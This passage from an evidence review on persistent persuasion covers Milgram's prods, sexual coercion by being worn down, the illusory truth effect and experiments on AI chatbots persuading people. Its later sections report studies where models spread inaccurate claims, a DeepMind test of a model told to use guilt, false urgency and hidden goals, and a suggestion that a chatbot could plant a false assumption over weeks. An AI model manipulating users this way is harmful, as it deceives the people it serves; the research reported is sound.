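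If 100 people balked and these rates applied to each of them in turn, the first two prods would get about 81 to continue, the third would add two more and the fourth none. This decline is steeper than in most of the patterns considered earlier for a persuader who keeps asking, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that resistance gives way under repeated demands.

Only the last prod, which told volunteers they had no choice, is clearly an order. Recordings from Milgram's own laboratory contain no sign that it worked there either. Some volunteers answered that they did have a choice, and one said, "If this were Russia maybe, but not in America." The order seems to have reminded them that they could refuse, as reactance theory would predict.

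The order of the prods complicates this reading, because the fourth went only to people who had already resisted three times and might have failed whatever its wording. Haslam and colleagues therefore ran an online experiment in which each of 100 people saw only one of the prods. Participants were asked to choose an insulting word for each of 30 groups in photographs, starting with the Ku Klux Klan and ending with a family walking in a park. After each choice, they saw their prod again and could click to continue or stop. Those told that the experiment required them to continue went further than both those told that they had no choice and those told "Please continue".

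Haslam and colleagues conclude that people continued because they wanted to help science, and that orders undermined that motivation. The result is good evidence that wording matters, but weaker evidence about persistence, because everyone saw the prod after every picture, including people who had not resisted. Each group also had only 25 people, and clicking an insulting word is much milder than apparently hurting someone.

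Burger's figures are limited because he stopped the procedure at 150 volts to protect his participants. People who have already gone much further might respond differently to a third or fourth prod. Alan Elms, a psychologist who worked on the original experiments, objected that stopping at 150 volts removed much of the stress that made them interesting. *Obedience Lite* (Elms, 2016) calls the result a milder version of obedience.

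Milgram's experimenter was also more persistent than the four prods suggest. Gibson (2013), in *'The last possible resort'*, went back to the recordings and described a further prod that later accounts had left out, as well as departures from the script. Using Milgram's results to estimate the effect of four polite requests therefore undercounts the requests.

Volunteers who continued were often far from convinced. According to FORRT's *Obedience to Authority*, an open textbook chapter, they trembled, sweated and stammered, and many tried to help the learner by stressing the correct answer. They seem to have complied without coming to agree. But Jarrett (2017) reports that most participants did not think the learner was in real danger (*New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the "obedience experiments" were not really dangerous*). Someone who continued for that reason was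 not acting against their judgement, or at least not to the extent that the usual account suggests.

### Being worn down by someone close

Strangers usually stop after one or two requests, but partners may ask for the same thing for months. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention includes a question about this in its National Intimate Partner and Sexual Violence Survey, which 15,609 adults took between September 2023 and September 2024.

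The survey asked people whether they had had sex with someone after that person pressured them in any of three ways (Smith, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Methodology Report*). One was "Wearing you down by repeatedly asking for sex, or showing they were unhappy". Another covered lies, false promises and threats to end the relationship or spread rumours. The third covered the use of influence or authority, for example by a boss or teacher. The survey counts a yes to any of these as sexual coercion.

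The first two rows below come from Leemis, Zhang Kudon and colleagues (2025), in its *Sexual Violence Data Brief*, and the last two from Zhang Kudon, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in its *Intimate Partner Violence Data Brief*:

| Sexual coercion | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| By anyone, ever | 20.3% | 6.0% |
| By anyone, in the past 12 months | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| By an intimate partner, ever | 14.2% | 2.9% |
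| By an intimate partner, in the past 12 months | 2.2% | 0.3% |

These rates combine all three kinds of pressure, so the share of women who reported being worn down could be anything up to 20.3%. The answer about being worn down also covers both repeated requests and displays of unhappiness. Only 16.5% of eligible people responded. Smith and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, partly because some victims do not disclose what happened. They also advise against comparing the figures with earlier years, because the method and the questions have changed.

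The survey shows that many people have had sex they did not want after pressure without physical force, but it cannot show how often repeated requests were the cause. Its questions cover only pressure that ended in sex, so it leaves out everyone who kept refusing, much as collections of false confessions leave out suspects who never confessed. The phrase "wearing you down" also includes a causal explanation, which respondents must accept or reject as a whole. And people may give in because they depend on their partner for a home or fear their partner's anger, which has little to do with how often the partner asks.

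Smaller studies of college students count some of the refusals. *Exploring Definitions and Prevalence of Verbal Sexual Coercion*, a research review, cites one in which 60% of women gave in to a partner's verbal pressure after showing by words or actions that they did not consent. In another, 66% reported repeated requests after a refusal, but just as many reported threats of harm. The 60% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often asking again would work without other pressure. It does show that people who have refused often give in to someone they know.

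### Why people say yes when they would rather not

One request is often enough to get a reluctant yes. The social psychologist Vanessa Bohns has studied this by having people ask strangers for favours, including vandalising a library book. According to Michigan Public (2022), the people asking expected 28% of strangers to agree to that request, but 64% did. The Association for Psychological Science's *Why "Yes" Is More Powerful Than "No"* reports that participants in studies by Bohns and colleagues have made requests of more than 14,000 strangers, and that they consistently underestimate how likely people are to agree.

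In *The Unavoidable Trap of Politeness*, Bohns explains this with the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the image of themselves that people present in public. Good manners require people to protect each other's face as well as their own. Refusing can imply that the requester is untrustworthy or has asked for something improper, and it feels bad to let someone down. The requester tends to overlook this and assumes that saying no is easy.

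Observers make the same mistake about more serious requests. Sommers and Bohns (2019), in *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent*, asked people in a laboratory to unlock their phones and hand them over for a search. According to Criminal Legal News' *It's Time to Reconsider Consent Searches*, 97% of one group and 90% of another complied, although 86% and 88% of separate groups had predicted that a reasonable person would refuse. A follow-up, *Consent searches and underestimation of compliance* (Sommers and Bohns, 2024), found that people who only imagined the request felt freer to refuse than those who faced it. Offering a bonus for accurate predictions did not correct the mistake. Judges deciding whether someone consented freely may therefore overestimate how free that person felt.

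If social discomfort makes people agree to requests, fewer should agree by email than in person. Roghanizad and Bohns (2016), in *Ask in Person*, had 45 students each ask ten strangers to fill in a questionnaire, either in person or by email. About 72% of strangers agreed in person and 2% by email, although the students had expected roughly half to agree in both cases. Part of the gap must come from emails being easy to ignore, which lets people refuse without saying no.

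They ran a second experiment to find out why. People who had agreed to a paid questionnaire were then asked to edit a document for free. About 78% agreed in person and 35% by email. On average, those asked by email would have felt slightly less uncomfortable refusing (2.98, against 3.35 in person), but they trusted the requester much less (4.37, against 5.66) and had less sympathy for them. These results suggest that asking by email reduces trust more than it reduces awkwardness. The email figures are shaky, though, because only 44 of the 210 people who received the message replied, and the researchers repeatedly drew from those 44 to simulate a full sample.

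Guilt should be the weakest of these motives when the requester is a machine, since refusing a chatbot disappoints nobody unless the user believes it has feelings or is asking on behalf of a person. A sense of obligation should weaken too, because a program gives up nothing when it reduces its demands, though even a week of chat might restore some of it. Awkwardness may last longer, since politeness is partly a habit. Trust could be lower or higher than it is with a human requester. An email from a stranger arouses suspicion, but someone who has relied on a chatbot for months may trust it more than they would a student with a clipboard.

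An experiment could test this by telling half the participants that the written messages came from a person and the other half that the same messages came from a program. After each refusal, the requester would ask again, either for the same favour or for a smaller one. If guilt and obligation explain door-in-the-face, asking for a smaller favour should increase agreement much less when participants think a program is asking. If people give in mainly because repeated requests are tiring, it should make little difference who they think is asking.

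## Experiments on repeating a claim

People rate a statement as more likely to be true when they have met it before, even if the repetition adds no evidence. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. Most of the experiments use trivia, which participants read on a screen and have no particular reason to resist.

### The basic effect

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) reported the first demonstration of this effect in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*. In three sessions, two weeks apart, college students rated how certain they were that each of 60 plausible statements about subjects such as politics, sport and the arts was true or false. One true statement, quoted in *That's just like, your opinion, man* (2023), was that if a man in Malaysia goes to jail for being drunk, his wife goes too. Some statements appeared in every session, and the rest were new each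 time. From one session to the next, the students rated the repeated statements as more likely to be true, whether or not they were, while ratings of the new statements did not change.

Most later experiments have two stages. Participants first read a list of statements while doing a task such as rating how interesting each one is. Minutes or weeks later, they rate the truth of each statement in a second list, which mixes old statements with new ones. The effect of repetition is the difference between the average truth ratings of the old and new statements.

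*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026), the newest review of this research, pools 182 studies with 31,184 participants. It estimates that one earlier exposure to a statement raises its truth rating by 0.37 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average repeated statement is rated higher than about 64% of new ones. The 0.37 estimate is corrected for small studies that probably went unpublished because they found no effect. This correction is necessary because an earlier review found that 96% of studies of the effect reported a statistically significant result.

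This is a modest change. In *The Trajectory of Truth*, Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021) asked people to rate trivia from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true). New statements averaged 4.14 and repeated ones 4.52, a gap equivalent to about six points on a scale from 0 to 100. The effect is also smaller for material that resembles ordinary reading. Ye and colleagues found an effect of 0.41 standard deviations for plain statements but only 0.17 for news headlines, possibly because people are more careful with anything that looks like social media.

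### Why familiar statements seem true

The leading explanation is that people take the ease of processing a statement, which psychologists call "processing fluency", as a sign that it is true. They have learned to do this because easily processed information is often true in daily life. Repetition also makes a statement quicker and easier to read, and people are better at noticing the ease than at identifying its cause. They therefore apply the same rule even when a statement is easier to read only because they read it ten minutes earlier.

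If this is right, anything that makes a statement easier to read should make it seem truer, even without repetition. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* cites experiments in which a clearer colour contrast between text and background had this effect. Researchers have also reversed the illusory truth effect by teaching participants to associate ease with falsehood. *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* (2026) uses response times to show that people read repeated material faster, but also leaned towards answering "true" and seemed to gather support for the statement more quickly. Easier reading may therefore be only part of the explanation.

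Another theory, compatible with this one, is that repetition strengthens the links in memory between the ideas in a statement, so the statement seems to fit better with what the person already knows.

Neither theory requires people to count each hearing as new evidence, as persuasion bias does. Someone could know that repeating a claim proves nothing and still find that the claim sounds right. But according to Henderson and colleagues, people who can see why a claim feels fluent may correctly attribute the feeling to repetition and discount it. This matters for persistent persuasion because the repetition is easy to notice when a persuader makes the same point six times in ten minutes.

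### What further repetitions add

Almost all these studies showed a statement three times or fewer, which says little about a persuader who keeps going. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, went much further. They recruited people online and had them rate how interesting they found a series of true but obscure facts, such as the length of a giraffe's pregnancy. Each fact appeared for four seconds at a time, up to nine times in one experiment and up to 27 in another. A week later, the participants rated the old facts and some new ones from 1 (not truthful) to 6 (very truthful):

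| Earlier exposures | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | |
| 5 | 4.49 | |
| 7 | 4.49 | |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | | 4.72 |
| 27 | | 4.87 |

In the second experiment, a single exposure produced half of the total rise. The next eight exposures together raised the average by 0.52 points, or about 0.07 each. The last 18 added 0.09 points in total, which could easily be due to chance.

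Hassan and Barber describe the relationship as logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of the number of exposures raises the ratings by roughly the same amount. They showed that a logarithmic curve fits better than a straight line, but they did not test it against a curve that stops rising. A logarithmic curve fitted to the five averages in the second experiment would climb by about a third of a point between nine and 27 exposures, several times the actual rise in the ratings. Hassan and Barber also note that the ratings seem to level off after nine exposures.

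Whether ratings keep rising logarithmically or level off would matter a great deal for a persuader that never tired. *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* (2021) opens with a line from Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*: "Sixty-two thousand four hundred repetitions make one truth." If the logarithmic curve held indefinitely, the average rating would reach the top of the scale after fewer than 1,000 exposures. If ratings level off, 62,400 exposures would have little more effect than nine. Nobody can tell which is right from an experiment that ended at 27 exposures, although its ratings look more like they level off.

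The samples were also small, with 51 people in one experiment and 57 in the other, a little over half of those who finished the first session. Hassan and Barber suspect that an hour of trivia bored participants into paying less attention, and that this inattention made the effect larger. On the other hand, everyone saw all the repetitions in a single sitting, and the same laboratory has preliminary results suggesting that repetitions work better when spread out.

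### Statements people know to be false

In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015), Lisa Fazio and colleagues found that repetition made even statements that contradict common knowledge seem truer, such as the claim that the Atlantic is the largest ocean on Earth. Researchers had long assumed that repetition could affect only claims that people were unsure about.

They also compared two accounts of how people decide whether a statement is true. In the first, people search their memory for the answer and rely on how easy the statement feels only if they find nothing. In the second, people immediately judge a statement true if it feels easy, and search their memory only if it doesn't. The second account fitted the results better, which suggested that people can accept a familiar falsehood even when they know the right answer.

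*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025), by Anat Shechter and Karl Christoph Klauer, disputes that conclusion. Shechter and Klauer found a technical flaw in how Fazio's team had written the memory-first model. Once they corrected it, the two models explained seven existing data sets about equally well. The memory-first model did better in both of their new experiments, which included 324 people. They also point out that in 2015 Fazio's team counted a falsehood as "known" if as few as 60% of a separate group answered correctly, so many participants may have been unsure.

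In one of the new experiments, repetition raised the share of "true" answers by 0.37 standard deviations for true statements, 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.17 for absurd ones. Knowledge seems to weaken the effect without removing it. In the other experiment, however, reminding people of a relevant fact just before each statement did not reduce the effect.

Lacassagne, Béna and Corneille (2022), in *Is Earth a Perfect Square?*, tested only absurd claims, such as that elephants run faster than cheetahs. They showed 232 Americans eight such claims five times each, then asked them to rate the truth of these and new ones from −50 (definitely false) to 50 (definitely true). New claims averaged −43.6 and repeated ones −41.2, a difference of 2.4 points on a 100-point scale, so participants still rated the repeated claims close to definitely false.

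About 53% of the participants rated the repeated claims as truer than the new ones, 19% showed no difference and 28% rated the repeated claims as less true. Each person rated only eight claims of each kind, so chance alone would lead some people to rate the repeated claims lower on average. The 28% figure therefore does not necessarily mean that repetition irritated those people into greater disbelief.

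Repetition can also affect belief in claims about issues on which people have taken a side, as *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* found. This is evidence that the effect isn't limited to trivia, though someone who accepts climate science may never have thought about a particular sceptical claim.

### Warnings, first judgements and delays

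General warnings that some of the statements are false do little to reduce the effect of repetition. Ye and colleagues put the effect at 0.34 standard deviations in experiments that gave such a warning before people first saw the statements and 0.44 in those that did not, a difference that could be due to chance. A warning just before the final ratings made no difference. People seem to need information about the particular statement. When experimenters indicated at the first exposure that a statement was false, for example by attributing it to an unreliable source, people later rated it as slightly less true than a new one.

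The effect of repetition depends heavily on what people do when they first see a claim. If they were doing an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting the claim was, the effect averaged 0.42 standard deviations. If they were judging whether it was true, the effect fell to 0.10, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Some studies suggest that this protection wears off after about two days.

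A person who objects to a claim has already judged whether it is true. The illusory truth effect should therefore be weakest, at least for a day or two, in the people a persistent persuader is trying to win over, and strongest in people who didn't judge the claim because they were thinking about something else.

Researchers disagree about how long the effect lasts. Henderson and colleagues tested the same people immediately after they had read trivial statements once, and again after a day, a week and a month, using different statements each time. They analysed results from 567 people and found the effect at all four points, though it shrank over time. In the studies that Ye and colleagues pooled, the effect averaged 0.46 standard deviations with no delay and 0.25 after more than a week, but they found no consistent trend after allowing for other differences between the experiments.

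### When arguments and advertisements wear out

People respond differently when the repeated material is an argument meant to persuade them. In 1979 the psychologists John Cacioppo and Richard Petty played students a recorded argument one, three or five times. Students who heard it three times agreed with it more than those who heard it once or five times, and they thought of fewer counterarguments. Probably a second or third hearing helps people take in the argument, and after that they get bored and start looking for faults.

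An experiment by Koch and Zerback, which Hassan and Barber describe, shows how the two reactions can work against each other. Participants read a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit scheme, which makes small loans to poor people. The claim that microcredit had reduced poverty in emerging nations appeared one, three, five or seven times. Repetition seemed to make the claim itself more believable, but it also made readers suspect that the founder was trying to persuade them, so they trusted him less and resisted the claim. Koch and Zerback separated these reactions with a statistical model rather than by varying them independently, so the size of each is uncertain.

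Advertisers call the early gains from repetition "wear-in" and the later losses "wear-out". A meta-analysis by Schmidt and Eisend found that attitudes became more favourable up to about ten exposures to an advertisement and then declined. Another meta-analysis, by Montoya and colleagues, found a much later peak, at about 62 exposures, in people's liking for unfamiliar and initially neutral things that nobody was trying to sell, such as symbols.

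These peaks are not directly comparable, because the studies measured different outcomes (agreement, attitudes to advertising and liking). But they suggest that repetition stops helping sooner when people can tell that someone wants something from them. Somebody who has just refused a persuader almost certainly knows this, so their peak might come after very few repetitions, or they might have no peak.

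### From a higher rating to a belief

In Henderson and colleagues' study, repetition raised the average rating from just above the midpoint of the scale to about half a point above the midpoint. Someone who gives such a rating is guessing that the statement is probably true and might drop that guess as soon as anyone questioned it, so the rating is not enough to show internalisation.

People who rate a repeated claim as more true may not always find it more believable. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) points out that most experiments ask only about truth, although familiarity is known to raise ratings of other qualities, such as how likeable or important something is. In these experiments, a participant who feels vaguely more positive about a familiar sentence can express this only through the truth rating.

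Mikell and Powell (2022), in *Does mere exposure to ideas encourage belief in them?*, devised a better test. A person who really believes something should also accept what follows from it. If you believe that the Tour de France has taken place every year since 1903, you should also think it went ahead during the world wars. Mikell and Powell showed people false statements, such as the claim that the Tour has run every year, in a true-or-false quiz that gave no reason to believe them. Later they asked the participants about the implications, which they had not seen before.

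The researchers expected no effect, because familiarity should not make an unfamiliar statement more believable. Instead, people's answers moved in the direction that the false statements implied. This happened even when a false statement implied that a true one was false, which familiarity cannot explain. The change was about a third as large as among people who had been told that the original statements were facts. That estimate was barely distinguishable from zero, but a second experiment produced a clearer one. The first experiment found no illusory truth effect for the original statements in its main comparison, perhaps because the participants had already judged them in the quiz.

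So reading a claim can influence what people infer as well as how they rate the claim itself. Udry and Barber (2024), in *The illusory truth effect*, report that repetition also makes people more willing to share news headlines. Both findings suggest something more than a passing feeling of familiarity, but these effects are far smaller than the change in Peter Reilly, who concluded that he had killed his mother. Reilly had received what looked like strong evidence, whereas participants in repetition experiments receive none and become only slightly less sceptical of a trivial claim.

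### Repetition in a live conversation

None of the experiments described here repeated a claim to someone who could reply. The participants read statements or listened to a recording, and if they disagreed, nobody tried to change their minds. This is a serious gap in the study of persistence. The AI interviewer that questioned witnesses to a robbery repeated false details in conversation, but only to people who had just accepted them. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* uses AI to study repetition, but its language models play the users of a simulated social network, so it measures how claims affect models rather than people.

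Someone who argues with a chatbot is judging the claim, can see that the chatbot is repeating itself and probably knows that it is trying to persuade them. Each of these should weaken the illusory truth effect. If the chatbot keeps insisting, the experiments with arguments and advertisements suggest that the repetition will soon make it less persuasive.

A claim may be more persuasive when it comes up in passing. For example, a chatbot might mention the same false assumption over several weeks while helping someone with recipes, travel plans and a cover letter. The user would have no reason to judge the assumption, and would not notice the repetition or feel pushed. The wording can also change. In the 16 results that Ye and colleagues found for paraphrased statements, the effect was at least as large as for exact repetition.

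## Experiments with a single AI conversation

In most experiments on AI persuasion, a paid participant rates a statement, exchanges messages with a chatbot for about ten minutes and then rates the statement again. Unlike someone reading a list of trivia, the participant can object and the chatbot can reply. But chatbots write faster than people and can draw on more facts, so their success alone does not show that persistence works. Some researchers have tried to separate the effects of these advantages by removing them one at a time.

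### One message or a whole conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these studies, covering 76,977 British adults, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Each participant had up to ten turns with a model that argued for a set position. Participants could stop after two turns and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven turns, or nine minutes.

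Other participants only read a 200-word persuasive message from one of the same models. The message moved opinion by about 7 percentage points and the conversation by about 10, so persistence can explain at most the remaining 3 points. It probably explains less, because the conversations also contained more information and could address each person's objections.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, took such conversations apart more thoroughly. They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. An AI then argued against the theory, though AI can also argue for such theories. Across two experiments with 2,193 people, the researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time:

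| What the AI did | Average fall in belief, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
| Argued as usual | 10.9 |
| Argued after participants learned that it would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Argued in what participants thought was a debate | 11.9 |
| Kept its replies as short as possible | 13.8 |
| Gave information without trying to persuade | 11.6 |
| Tried to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |
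| **Second experiment** | |
| Argued as usual | 14.6 |
| Sent a single message tailored to the person | 11.8 |
| Chatted about something unrelated | 1.4 |

The single message kept about 79% of the conversation's effect, although the true figure could be anywhere from 58% to 100%. Removing the facts and reasoning was the only change that clearly made the AI less persuasive. That version still told people that their theory was false, and it used more stories and appeals to empathy, so it is fairly close to a test of insistence without evidence. It had little more effect than a chat about cats and dogs did in the second experiment.

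A longer exchange also gives people more chances to leave. In the second experiment, about 5% of those in the full conversation dropped out before the final rating, compared with less than 1% of those who got one message. The results hardly changed when Costello and colleagues counted everyone who left as unpersuaded, but these conversations were short, and dropouts could matter more in a much longer one.

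### AI against skilled human persuaders

If tirelessness gives AI an advantage, AI should be more persuasive than people are. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 targets and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each target rated a British policy proposal and then exchanged messages with either an AI or a human persuader, without knowing which. The conversations typically lasted six turns and 14 minutes, and targets could end them after the second turn.

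| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people from a website for paid research | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |

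The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues for the experiment, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Even so, 48% of people who had initially opposed the proposal supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

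Forty-three debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool based on the AI that had beaten them. They could read its instructions, see how much each of their conversations had persuaded the target, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only about 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance.

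Many of the human persuaders held several conversations in a row, and Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that they became less effective. Fatigue therefore does not seem to explain the AI's lead in conversations this short. Fatigue could still matter in an argument that lasts all night, as the questioning of Ashcraft did.

### Slowing the AI down

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and started to arrive in less than a second, while the elite debaters wrote 54 words at a time and took about 95 seconds. In their second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues therefore added an AI that had to roughly match the debaters' message length and response time.

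The slowed AI was no more persuasive than the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 pp and a plausible range of about 1.7 pp either way. The slowed AI was also 4.2 pp less persuasive than the unrestricted AI, although its conversations were almost as long (6.4 turns against 6.5). The coached debaters' conversations were shorter, at 4.7 turns.

This is the best evidence so far on whether AI persuades people through persistence. The slowed AI could not get tired and kept people talking for longer than the debaters did, but the extra turns gave it no measurable advantage. The unrestricted AI's lead seems to come from how much text it can produce in a given time. At these averages, it would write about 1,900 words in a conversation, and the slowed AI would write about 350.

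The researchers restricted length and speed together, so their experiment cannot show which mattered more. Targets rated the slowed AI about 12 points lower out of 100 on both the strength of its arguments and how much it taught them. Their ratings of how well it understood them fell by about half as much, which suggests that they missed the information more than feeling understood. But Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, instant replies might also leave people less time to think of objections.

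Writing more overlaps with one form of persistence, since a persuader who writes five times as much is in a sense talking for longer. But the AI wrote this much whether the target agreed immediately or kept refusing.

### The number of claims

The unrestricted AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation, and the slowed AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. Hackenburg and colleagues found a similar pattern in their 2025 study. When they told the models to concentrate on facts and evidence, the average effect rose from 8.3 to 10.6 percentage points, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 percentage points more persuasion.

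Some results fit this explanation less well. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, so they still made fewer than five. The slowed AI made more than twice as many, so by this explanation it should have been more persuasive than the coached debaters, but it only matched them. Each claim may be more persuasive when a person makes it, perhaps because people choose better claims than AI does.

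Costello and colleagues also cut the AI's claims by about a third, from 26 to 18, and halved the length of its replies without weakening its effect. This can be reconciled with the slowed-AI experiment, in which cutting the claims by two-thirds reduced the effect by 4.2 percentage points. If the same relationship held for conspiracy theories, and equal percentage cuts had equal effects, losing a third of the claims would reduce the effect by only about 1.5 points. The results of Costello and colleagues just about allow for a reduction of that size.

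Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found stronger evidence that telling a model to concentrate on information does not always make it more persuasive. In the two experiments reported in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, with 19,145 Americans, the same instruction made the Claude and Grok models more persuasive but the GPT models substantially less so. In the first experiment, for example, GPT-4.1 raised support for its position by 12.7 percentage points with the instruction and 17.1 without it.

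It is also unclear why extra claims would persuade people. Each claim might add a little weight, or a longer list might be more likely to include an argument that a particular person finds convincing. In the second case, making more claims would work like asking more often, because each claim is another attempt. People might also take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, which would resemble persuasion bias, the mistake of counting repeated evidence as new.

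The most worrying finding is that, in the 2026 experiments, inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and people felt they had learned from both. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether the target suspected them of lying. In the 2025 study, the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

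If false claims worked as well as true ones, the change in opinion did not depend on the quality of the evidence. But participants had no practical way to check dozens of statistics during a 14-minute chat. The researchers also did not randomly assign people to hear true or false claims, so the comparison shows only a correlation.

### Changes from turn to turn

Most of these experiments measured opinions only before and after the conversation, so they cannot show when people changed their minds. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people for their opinion after every message from the AI. In the standard version, OpenAI's GPT-5 argued against the person's original view for four turns.

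The researchers sorted people into two groups by how their beliefs had changed. The 44 people in one group moved only about 4 points out of 100 towards the AI's position. The 40 people in the other group moved sharply towards it at first, then part of the way back, and ended about 44 points closer to it than they began. The average change across both groups would be about 23 points, but hardly anyone moved by close to that amount.

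The people who changed their minds moved more in the earlier turns than in the later ones, and the rest barely moved. This fits the idea that some people are open to an argument and respond to it quickly, while others are not. If people's resistance had been wearing out, their beliefs should have moved more in the later turns.

But four turns are too few to show whether people would eventually wear down. The sorting method also produces as many groups as the researcher asks for, and Moore and colleagues say their groups mostly reflect how far people moved overall. Asking for a rating after every message may also have encouraged people to keep their answers steady.

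It is unclear how much resistance the chatbots in any of these experiments had to overcome. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, a typical participant wrote 68 words over seven turns, while the chatbot wrote 614. About ten words a turn leaves little room for a sustained argument.

An AI may persuade people partly because they see little point in arguing with a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some thought they were talking to an AI and others to a person, but an AI wrote all the replies. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less, and it persuaded them more. In pilot studies, people said that an AI has no real opinions or that its position is fixed, so they could not change its mind.

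This effect cannot easily explain the AI's lead over the debaters, because the researchers did not tell those targets who was writing to them. People may also argue harder about their politics than about exercise. But if Tomaino is right, a chatbot that never concedes a point could discourage people from arguing, which is one of the main ways they resist persuasion.

### Adding manipulation

Police interrogators combine persistence with deception and emotional pressure, and a chatbot could do the same. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports nine studies that tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, on the topics of public policy, investments and food supplements.

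One group talked for at least five turns with an AI that had a hidden goal and was told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. A second group talked to an AI that had the same kind of goal but was told not to deceive anyone or make up information. A third group read one-sided arguments on cards.

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the first AI's replies contained at least one manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8% of the second's. Both AIs persuaded more people than the cards did, but Akbulut and colleagues found no significant difference between the two AIs. The extra manipulation made more difference on other topics, strengthening more people's existing views about investments and reversing more people's preferences about supplements.

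Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, while attacks on other people or groups and attempts to make participants doubt their surroundings were associated with more. These are correlations, so an AI might have tried guilt mainly when someone was already resisting persuasion.

The AI was least effective in the supplement conversations, where participants also found it more repetitive than on the other topics. That fits earlier evidence that people tire of repeated arguments. But the cards about supplements were unusually persuasive, which would also make the AI look weaker by comparison. The researchers counted eight manipulative tactics, but simply continuing after a refusal wasn't one of them, so their results are better evidence about what a chatbot adds to persistence than about the effect of persistence itself.

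### Signing and donating

An AI might get someone to act without changing what they believe. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), chatbots asked British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates, and they could give up at any point.

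The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Concentrating on facts about the issue changed people's opinions most but was the least effective of the AI's eight approaches at getting them to sign, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. The most effective approach for getting signatures combined all the others, including asking for a series of growing commitments, and raised signing by 23.7 points.

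The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, so the AI often seems to have persuaded them to act on a view they held rather than to give in against their judgement. The effect on opinions was concentrated among people who did not yet support the cause. A study that counted only signatures could mistake people acting on their existing views for people changing their minds.

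The last experiment in the comparison with human persuaders also measured behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from a company that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. Each person being persuaded received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it after talking to a canvasser or an AI. Those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more than people who had chatted about something unrelated, and those who talked to the AI gave about 21p more.

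The AI's instructions were to explain what individual donations achieve, so the result is again mainly evidence that relevant information persuades people. The difference is large for a conversation of about ten minutes. But people only had to agree to give away a few pence from an unexpected bonus, so the result may not extend to decisions that they would regret.

### What remains months later

In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after a month and found that between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained. The researchers in the 2026 study waited longer. In September 2026, they asked 2,782 people from the first three experiments for their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversations. The results below cover only conversations with a follow-up:

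| Persuader | Shift immediately after | Shift 5 to 10 months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp |
| Humans | 7.3 pp | 0.4 pp (could be zero) |

About one-seventh of the AI's effect remained, and its advantage over the humans was only 1.5 percentage points. The effect on donations was no longer detectable when people received another £1 about four and a half months later.

This is a poor result if the test is whether people still endorse the change after the persuader has gone. But a sincere opinion can also fade, because people forget statistics, hear the other side and lose interest in a subject they discussed once with a stranger. The small effect that remains lasted for months, which is hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers.

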